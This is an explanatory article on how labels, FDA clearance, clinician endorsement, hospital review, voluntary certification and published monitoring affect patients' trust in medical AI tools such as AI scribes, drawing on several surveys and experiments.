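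A label on other AI software could make an unlabeled scribe look worse. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen an AI system with a label had less confidence in the competence of a second system without one. The researchers told participants that the second system had no label, which few hospitals would do. But a hospital that advertises its diagnostic software as "FDA-cleared" may lead some patients to ask whether the software that writes their notes is cleared too.

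### What could take the place of certification

Clinicians seem to be the most promising substitute for certification. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, a clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by more than FDA approval did. But patients may value the doctor's work more than the doctor's recommendation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, checking by the patient's own provider had about twice the effect of an endorsement by medical experts. A doctor who uses a scribe and says "I read every note before I sign it" gives patients the assurance they seem to want most, but it won't mean much if the doctor is too busy to read the notes.

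Doctors also need to know what they are vouching for. W. Nicholson Price, one of Bracic's co-authors, told Wighton (2026, *Medical AI*) that clinicians should know whether their AI performs well and who has certified it, and be prepared to tell patients. A doctor whose AI scribe came with a software update may not know either of these things. Doctors also have their own interest in praising a tool that saves them typing.

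**Hospital governance** had a smaller effect in the survey, at 7.8 points. Bracic and colleagues note the irony, since local review can show that a tool works in the hospital where it is used and so may be the most relevant kind for a patient. Local review also depends on money and staff that many hospitals lack. Ontario's purchasing agency approved AI scribes that had recorded the wrong drugs, so a buyer's approval can reassure patients without giving them much reason to trust the tool. Even a careful committee may not know about every tool in use. Wolters Kluwer cites a survey in which 40% of healthcare professionals said they had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work.

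**Voluntary certification** could work as well as official approval if people respect the organisation behind it. In Bracic and colleagues' study, a certificate from the Mayo Clinic had the same effect as FDA approval. The clinic represented proposed "assurance laboratories", where developers could have their AI tested for performance and bias. But a new laboratory would not have the Mayo Clinic's reputation. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

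A voluntary label can at least cover what patients ask about. Scharowski and colleagues used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. An outside auditor checks the product, and the label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time. Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits and thought a label could ease their worries about data, but their doubts about how well the AI performed were harder to address. For an AI scribe, such a label might reassure patients about where their recordings go without showing whether the notes are accurate.

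Somebody also has to pay for the assessments. Frey and colleagues surveyed 46 representatives of European health authorities, hospitals and insurers. On average, they would pay about €7,000 more for an app assessment that greatly increased people's willingness to use the app than for one that increased it only slightly. That suggests there is a market for reassurance, but this market could reward assessors more for persuasive labels than for strict tests. The study was part of a project to promote one such assessment, and some of the researchers work for an organisation that reviews health apps.

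**Published monitoring** would show how a tool performs after hospitals start using it, which a certificate issued before sale cannot do. Zhu and colleagues found no significant benefit from promising proactive instead of reactive audits. But both versions promised an audit, so patients might still object to a tool that nobody monitors. Concrete results may be more persuasive than a description of the process. In interviews for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, several patients said accuracy figures and large test samples increased their trust. One patient would probably not trust a tool that was less than 75% accurate, and others wanted to know the possible consequences of its errors.

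An AI scribe can have a high accuracy rate per sentence and still make errors in many notes. Patients would learn more from the share of notes with a potentially dangerous error, and hospitals could use that figure to compare suppliers.

### How much an approval is worth

Some critics think certification deserves less trust than it gets. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that because the 510(k) route relies on a device's equivalence to an earlier one, it lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. *The illusion of safety*, a review of the FDA's public documents on AI devices, found that they often omitted how the maker had tested the tool and on which patients. *PROACTIVE-AI* cites research that criticises the heavy use of old data from a single hospital, even for high-risk devices.

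An approval can also cover less than patients assume. FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app, in which a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, but a patient who hears that the app is "FDA-cleared AI" could easily believe the agency evaluated a chatbot's medical advice.

Bracic and colleagues think FDA approval ensures only a baseline level of functioning, while national and local reviews can check whether a tool is useful in practice and works in a particular hospital. That baseline still has some value, because the maker had to show its evidence to an outsider and must report serious incidents after sale, which the maker of a non-device scribe does not have to do. Some tools also need trials of patient outcomes more than others do. For example, researchers can test whether software finds broken bones by comparing its results with those of experts, without following patients for years.

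This is a good reason to keep certification, but it does not show that patients interpret certification correctly. When Zhu and colleagues showed participants one label at a time, approval made them less inclined to seek a second opinion. That is sensible if the approval rests on good evidence that the device detects atrial fibrillation, but risky if the device has only been shown to resemble an older one.

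Certification may also make a failure more damaging to trust. OwnYourAI, a company website, summarises research in which unreliable performance reduced trust more when the AI system was certified, because people had expected more of it. This account is second-hand, but the explanation is plausible. An uncertified scribe might start with slightly less trust and lose less of it after a bad note.
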